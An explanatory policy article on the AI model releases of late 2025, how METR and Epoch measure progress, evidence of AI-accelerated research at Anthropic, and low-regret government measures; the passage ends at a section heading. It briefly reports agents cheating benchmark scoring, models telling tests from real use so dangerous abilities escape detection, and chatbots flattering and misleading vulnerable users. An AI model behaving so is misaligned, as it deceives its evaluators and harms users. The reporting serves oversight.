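# How governments and organisations can respond to rapid AI progress after the model releases of late 2025

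## What changed in late 2025?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four companies each released a new one: xAI with Grok 4.1, Google with Gemini 3, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI with GPT-5.2. The last three could carry out longer tasks than their predecessors, especially in software, and the same companies have since released far stronger models. Governments had few binding rules for such systems at the time. How they and other organisations should respond to such rapid progress has become an active political question in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere.

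### Models, weights and agents

A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on huge amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The computing power needed to train and run models is called compute, and in practice it comes from specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), for example, credits Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres for the company's large-scale training. More compute is only one way to improve a model. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (autumn 2025), attributes that year's gains largely to better training methods, with little need for larger training runs.

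Most leading companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the French company Mistral did with its Mistral 3 family, one of several December launches that S&P Global (2026) listed. Anthropic was able to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all customers in June 2026, but nobody can suspend a model that people have already copied onto their own machines.

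An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. When asked to fix a faulty program, an agent reads the files, changes some of them, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. A chatbot and an agent may well run on the same model, but the agent has tools and permission to keep going.

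People compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A frequently cited one is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real faults in existing software projects. Companies run many of these tests on their own models and choose which results to publish, so launch-day scores deserve some suspicion. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also warn that developers sometimes tune a model to a benchmark in ways that do not carry over to real use. Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test in which the model plays an airline agent and is expected to refuse to change a basic economy ticket. Opus 4.5 noticed that the airline's policy allowed cabin upgrades and changes to upgraded tickets, so it proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing it, which was scored as a failure.

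### Who tests and tracks the models

Five bodies recur in any account of this subject.

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for the American government.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them for the British government, and also wrote Inspect, a free testing program that many other evaluators use.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.
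- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), aims to assess the risk of losing control of them across the whole industry.
- Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on models, chips and data centres, and merges many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

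### Four releases in 25 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went first, on 17 November. Grok 4.1 was mainly a better conversationalist. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that in blind comparisons users preferred it to the previous Grok about 65% of the time, and that it made fewer factual errors. It also took first place on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers, with a rating of 1483. The lead lasted a day. xAI's announcement gives no results at all for long software tasks, and Grok 4.1 belongs in this story mostly because of its date.

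Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November with a rating of 1501. According to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), the model beat its predecessor by a wide margin on every major benchmark. They also report its results on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and usually fails by losing track of the task. Gemini 3 Pro made consistent decisions throughout the year and earned more than its rivals. On the same day, Google launched Antigravity, a programming environment in which agents work directly in the editor, the command line and the browser.

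The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tested the models independently. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on both text and images, in some tests by double-digit margins over models only weeks older. Claude Opus 4.5 came second. On the organisation's index of risky behaviour, however, Opus 4.5 had the best score of any frontier model and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth.

Anthropic announced Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to ForkLog. The model scored higher than any human candidate ever had on a two-hour exam that the company gives applicants for one of its engineering jobs and calls notoriously difficult. Anthropic notes that the exam does not measure collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years. In testimonials chosen by Anthropic, early customers described coding sessions in which the model worked alone for 30 minutes without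 losing quality, and a restructuring of two codebases by three coordinated agents. At least one heavy user did change his habits. Boris Cherny, who works for Anthropic and created its coding agent, Claude Code, later recalled deleting a conventional code editor after going weeks without opening it, in a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

OpenAI followed on 11 December with GPT-5.2, which it sold as a model for professional work and long-running agents. The headline result came from GDPval, OpenAI's own collection of well-specified office tasks from 44 occupations. Expert judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as a professional's or better in 70.9% of comparisons, against 38.8% for GPT-5, which was four months old. The improvement was real but smaller than these figures suggest, partly because they include ties. Clear wins rose from 35.5% to 49.8%, less than half the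 increase. OpenAI also notes that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked.

Scores on the standard coding tests barely moved in these weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%, GPT-5.1 76.3% and GPT-5.2 80.0%. The clearer change was in the length of the tasks that models could complete. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest on record at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* points out that the figure fell to 27 minutes for an 80% success rate. An engineer could now give the model half a day's work without supervising it, but still had to check whether it had succeeded.

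### What governments had in place

Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 and commissioned assessments from private firms, though no law required it to show the model to a government before release. CAISI's access to models was also voluntary, under agreements that its predecessor had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Companies could refuse access, and neither institute could block a model's release because of its test results.

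There were few binding rules, and most concerned disclosure. California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2026. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which went to Governor Kathy Hochul in December. The EU's AI Act already placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaching those duties until August 2026. In November, after pressure from the United States and the technology industry, the European Commission proposed delaying a separate set of rules, for "high-risk" uses of AI, until 2027.

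The US federal government, meanwhile, moved to limit state regulation of AI. According to S&P Global, an executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to tie broadband funding to states' compliance. The order did not create a federal framework to replace those laws. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories nonetheless wrote to the leading AI companies about chatbots that flatter and mislead vulnerable users, and asked for independent audits before release. They probably lacked the legal power to require such audits.

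### Release schedules and legislative schedules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under its timetable, the AI Office could first fine developers of such models more than five years after the first draft. New York moved much faster, but OpenAI still released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the about six months between the legislature's vote on the RAISE Act and the bill's delivery to the governor.

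This comparison is unfair to lawmakers. A model's version number doesn't measure how dangerous it is, as Grok 4.1 illustrates, and a well-drafted law still applies when a developer releases a new model. Governments can also act quickly when they choose to. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls on Anthropic's newest models within days of their launch.

Anything that depends on a description of current abilities goes out of date. The International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, first appeared in January 2025. An interim update followed in October because yearly reports were judged too slow. The update reported that leading systems answered about 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, up from about 5% at the start of the year. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% a few weeks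 later. A legal threshold or mandatory test based on the October figure would have needed revision before the end of the year.

### From late 2025 to December 2026

The models of late 2025 are now several generations old. Customers praised Opus 4.5 for working alone for half an hour. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described engineers who give Anthropic's newer models a codebase of several million lines and leave them to work for days. The same article puts GLM-5.2, a free download from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the same tier as America's most expensive models.

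Which model leads today depends on the work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own office. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of commercially valuable work but rates it poor at software engineering. The top model may not matter much for everyday purposes. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) still uses the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most things and keeps Fable 5.2 for long or difficult jobs.

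- 17 November to 11 December 2025: xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI release Grok 4.1, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.
- February 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6. A month later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, finds that forecasts made in January for the whole year already look too low.
- June 2026: Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use. Both are unavailable for nearly three weeks after the US government intervenes.
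- July 2026: Musk's company, by now called SpaceXAI, releases Grok 4.5, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. OpenAI's Sol is also out, after a delay for talks with the government.
- September 2026: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1, the pair that Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judges Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.
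- Later in November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon join the comparisons.
- December 2026: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are the leading public models.

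## How fast is AI improving, and how good are the measurements?

Most claims about the speed of AI progress are based on either METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete or the Epoch Capabilities Index. By both measures, progress sped up in 2024, and the newest models are well ahead of those from late 2025. Both measures also have serious weaknesses, so governments need to know which figures are reliable before using them.

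### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR assembles a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task stands on its own and has a result that a program can check.
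2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
3. The model attempts each task six times, as an agent. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program, and correct the scores.
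4. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, p is the model's chance of success, α reflects how strong the model is, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.4. The model's odds of success therefore fall by about a third every time the task doubles in length. Its predicted chance of success is 60% on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 40% on tasks twice as long.

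A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

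The people METR timed were also new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its task lengths are probably too long.

### From five hours to 27

METR's first estimate of the trend, published in March 2025, was that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 that December had a wide range, from under two hours to 21 hours, because the task set contained few tasks hard enough to test the model properly. The revised set, released in January 2026 as *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14.

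| Model | Old set: minutes (range) | New set: minutes (range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models had not changed, but the estimates for older ones fell and those for newer ones rose, which made the recent trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months.

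A model's horizon therefore depends on the task set used to measure it, and figures from different sets don't form one series. GPT-5 has a horizon of 138 minutes on the old set, and Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new one. Combining those figures gives a doubling time of 90 days, but the new set alone gives 188 days for the same two models. The old set alone gives 102 days, so an estimate from two data points is unreliable in any case. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, likewise treats its horizons as specific to that benchmark, since they depend on the choice of puzzles and on which people provide the human times.

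The January set also soon became too easy to measure models reliably. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results on a new set with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes because they come from different tests. Calculating a doubling time from those two figures gives nearly five months, which is not METR's estimate.

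Testing AI on harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. The results can also come late. METR published a time horizon for Gemini 3 Pro eleven weeks after Google released the model, and in May it still had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

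### What the doubling time means for a new law

Suppose a law takes 18 months from first draft to final vote. If the length of task that models can complete starts at 27 hours and doubles every seven months, it would grow about 6-fold in that time, to about 160 hours, or four working weeks. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold, to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Even in six months, it would grow 1.8-fold on the slower trend and 3.2-fold on the faster one.

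These are extrapolations, and METR's tasks are far shorter than 864 hours. A task 32 times as long is not 32 times as hard. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. If so, phrases such as "improving exponentially" and "a big leap" may describe the measure more than the models.

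Nguyen and Fithian found a clear case of this in METR's data. For AI models, difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and then it climbs again. So going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are ten-fold increases. This weakens the case for rapid progress in the years when models were passing through that range, starting with GPT-4, but not in the past year, when the leading models were already far beyond it.

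### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A strong model gets nearly everything right on an old benchmark and a weak one gets nearly everything wrong on a new benchmark, so a single test rarely covers more than a few years. Epoch solves this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. For a maths index of the same kind, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the chance that model i answers question j correctly as

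σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the question therefore gets it right half the time. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one tie the two together.

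The scale's units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this is a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. A score of 160 is harder to interpret than a task length of five hours, because it has no meaning outside the scale.

Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Companies train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training rewards the correct ones.

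Epoch tested the finding more carefully in an April 2026 report. It fitted eight curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models. The fourth measure, from a benchmark called WeirdML V2 that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch had only about a year of older data for it, so it could have missed a real change. But the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

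After the jump in 2024, scores rose quickly but steadily. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In November, Epoch's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Extending the trend from September 2024 would give about 167, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six months ahead of it. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Fable 5.2. A measurement fluke is less likely when two companies reach similar scores within weeks.

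It is too early to call this a second acceleration. Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results come in, so scores shift by a few points. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, whereas the November newsletter gives it 169. Part of the gap above the line may come from such revisions. Lee's breakdown also shows that a single score can hide differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra led the index at the time with 170 for mathematics, but its 164 for software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

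### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Past trends will be a poor guide if models begin to do much of the work of building their successors. METR investigated this at Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR had unusual access. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic shared data on each stage of training and the compute it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff.

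METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration is due to AI, and calculates that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

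Most of the public evidence is a chart of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the institute, Anthropic took Epoch's method and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public scores. On Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

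The chart has other possible explanations. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, reportedly a larger class than Opus, and a larger model can produce a jump that doesn't repeat. Mowshowitz, who is convinced that progress is accelerating, concedes that public models alone could fit a single jump, but the unreleased models count against it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, though smaller than METR's central estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises a separate concern that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks than to outside ones, which would inflate its own scores.

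METR says it saw stronger evidence than the chart. Outsiders can't assess it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they relied on redacted material. It adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

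The uncertainty matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. After reading the study, Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed that threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Outside readers cannot settle the disagreement.

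### How exact are the horizons?

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, although it usually comes from about four attempts and, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, is an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through to the final results.

METR's time horizons are fairly uncertain. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores attempts in which the person failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

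Doubling times held up much better, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the task times equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong, however, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

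Nguyen and Fithian went further and replaced METR's curve with more flexible ones, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. They recomputed the horizons of 26 models and do not dispute that growth has been exponential. Neither re-analysis gives much reason to think that the trend is a statistical mistake.

### Judgment and everyday work

A more damaging objection is that METR's main tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. METR doesn't make that claim, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when someone judges their work as a whole than when an automatic test does.

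The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longstanding sceptic of AI hype, told the magazine that this did not surprise him. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so models are behind on these tasks but still improving. This also matters for METR's Anthropic study, because choosing the next experiment takes judgment, and slow progress there could limit how much AI speeds up research.

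The largest numbers on the sceptical side draw on the companies' own data. In a post on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated its models' time horizons, meaning how long a task they can handle, in the company's own work. Google included similar figures in the technical description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared both sets of figures with the horizons predicted from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

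Naam also gives larger ratios, based on an expected horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is doubtful because Naam derived it from index scores, whereas METR's direct measurements in November reached only 27 hours at the much easier standard of 50%. The ratios of 33 and 41 also depend on a conversion from index scores, but they at least compare like with like.

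Differences in how tasks are timed explain some of the remaining gap. METR's times come from people who had never seen the task, while a company's engineers know their own code, so the same work counts as shorter inside the company. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. This could matter a great deal at 80% reliability, since no model can reach 80% if more than a fifth of the requests have no solution. However, these effects seem unlikely to account for a factor of 33. A good part of the gap is probably real, which fits the models' poor results in Hong's tests on Epoch's own office work.

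### Which figures can governments use?

An error in the horizon can be converted into a delay. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach any given task length by about four months. A factor of 33 moves it by 18 months, or by almost three years if the doubling time is seven months. Even Naam's gap would only postpone agents that can do long stretches of real work, by roughly the time it takes to pass one law.

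This assumes that horizons in real work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks. Naam argues that they don't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle the matter. If the gap keeps widening, governments can't use METR's trend to predict when AI will take over ordinary office work or research, and they will need regular figures from inside the companies. The strongest claims of acceleration concern Anthropic, which unfortunately has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data.

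Even with these caveats, the evidence shows fast progress on checkable tasks. METR's doubling times barely change under re-analysis, and Epoch's index, which draws on many other benchmarks, also began rising faster in 2024. For such tasks, a doubling time of between three and a half and seven months is a reasonable basis for planning, and recent data favour the faster end. The exact horizon of any one model is much less certain, and no law should depend on it. As for Anthropic, some acceleration is likely, since even the bottom of METR's range is above the old pace, but outsiders have to take its judgment of how much AI contributed on trust.

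How literally to take the horizons depends on the danger being assessed. Breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks quite closely, because the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again. A ministry responsible for cybersecurity should therefore give the benchmark trend more weight than one trying to predict unemployment among lawyers.

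## What evidence would justify acting before harm is certain?

Even if AI is improving as fast as the measurements suggest, a government still has to decide how much evidence of danger it needs before it acts. Rules written now may target the wrong danger, but waiting for a disaster means failing to prevent it, and frightened legislators may then write bad rules.

### Too early or too late

The British academic David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, people and businesses have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct later.

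Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call their version of Collingridge's dilemma the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about the technology becoming entrenched, but Bengio and colleagues point out that governments that act early may also entrench measures that don't work.

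*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two American examples of early attempts at regulation that were poorly targeted. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, so the threshold was never tested, but correcting it would have required a new bill.

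Institutions can also act late because they don't believe a trend. Winter and Bullock recall that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

Waiting doesn't always produce better evidence, either, and may not for a very long time if a government hasn't arranged for anyone to collect it. Much of the relevant information is inside a few companies, and outsiders will not get it unless someone requires or persuades the companies to share it. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers.

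### Warning time and lead time

Whether it is too early to act depends partly on warning time and lead time, both of which a government can estimate. Warning time is how long a danger is visible before it arrives. Lead time is how long a measure takes to work after an institution decides on it. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, a government that waits until it can see the danger will not have a working measure in place when the danger arrives.

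Suppose that models become dangerous in some way once they can complete tasks 16 times as long as they can now, which is four doublings away. METR's latest figure is 27 hours, so the threshold would be 432 hours, or about eleven working weeks. Suppose also that a government needs 24 months to build a body that can test for the danger.

| Doubling time | Warning time | Testing body is ready | Latest safe start |
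|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 14 months | 10 months late | 6.7 doublings ahead |
| 7 months | 28 months | 4 months early | 3.4 doublings ahead |

Dividing the lead time by the doubling time gives the number of doublings before the danger arrives by which the government must begin. It has to begin when the dangerous tasks are about 11 times as long as the tasks models can complete at that point on the slower trend, or about 100 times as long on the faster one. There would be hardly any direct evidence of the danger at that stage, so a minister who waits for it would in effect be choosing to act too late.

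The example leaves out several delays by assuming that someone notices the danger four doublings ahead and that the government decides the same day. Test results can come weeks after a model's release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Companies also use new models internally before they sell them.

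Nobody knows exactly what task length makes an ability dangerous, or whether task length is the right measure. If the horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, which is possible, the arrival date on the slower trend moves by more than eight months, twice the margin in the table. But progress may slow down, and a worried government might set up its testing body in one year instead of two. The calculation shows that a government should expect to have little direct evidence when it needs to begin, though it can't give a date.

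The problem is much worse if AI begins to accelerate its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. This depends largely on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI systems add research labour, but new ideas also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and fades if r is below 1. The paper cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

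If task lengths grew in step, the 14 months of warning in the table would shrink to about six weeks, which is too short for any government to recruit and equip a testing body. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They acknowledge that little data supports the estimates of r. It is also unclear whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the acceleration. But even a government that thinks this scenario unlikely could not wait for the acceleration to start before preparing for it.

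### The case for low-regret measures

A low-regret measure is worth its cost even if AI progress turns out slower or safer than feared. Winter and Bullock, who both work at the Institute for Law & AI, build a whole strategy on such measures. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or which policies will handle them best.
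- A technology with serious military uses will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently by collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, securing model weights against theft and hiring experts. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They cite an abandoned federal rule as an example of how light a reporting duty can be. Under it, about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months.

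The Institute for Progress, an American think tank known as IFP, reaches a similar position from the narrower question of automated AI R&D. It proposes that any measure taken now should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its dangers never arrive.
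4. It doesn't systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
5. It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

IFP also argues that if serious harm occurs while the government is unprepared, public pressure could produce crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. People who dislike regulation therefore have their own reason to want competent regulators.

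Winter and Bullock go too far when they call for spending nearly limitless money and political capital on this kind of preparation. They reason that even a 5% chance of helping with such a large transition would justify the expense many times over. The same reasoning would justify almost any programme that might help, and it gives no way to choose between programmes that compete for the same few experts.

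An ordinary cost-benefit calculation is enough to justify the cheaper measures. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year. If that money had only a 5% chance of preventing serious damage in a given year, it would break even if the damage prevented came to about $1.7 billion. One serious attack on hospitals or power companies could plausibly cost that much.

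Governments can also improve estimates of losses from AI before anything goes wrong. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be rough, since there is no record of AI disasters to work from, but people would have to write down which losses they expect and why.

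Some policies that their supporters call low-regret are not. IFP applies its criteria to 23 recommendations, which include better cybersecurity and biosecurity but also tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. Better cybersecurity is useful whatever happens to AI. Export controls cost companies sales and can provoke other countries, largely for nothing if advanced AI proved harmless. Export controls may still be good policy, but they need a stronger justification than low regret.

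### The case against extraordinary powers

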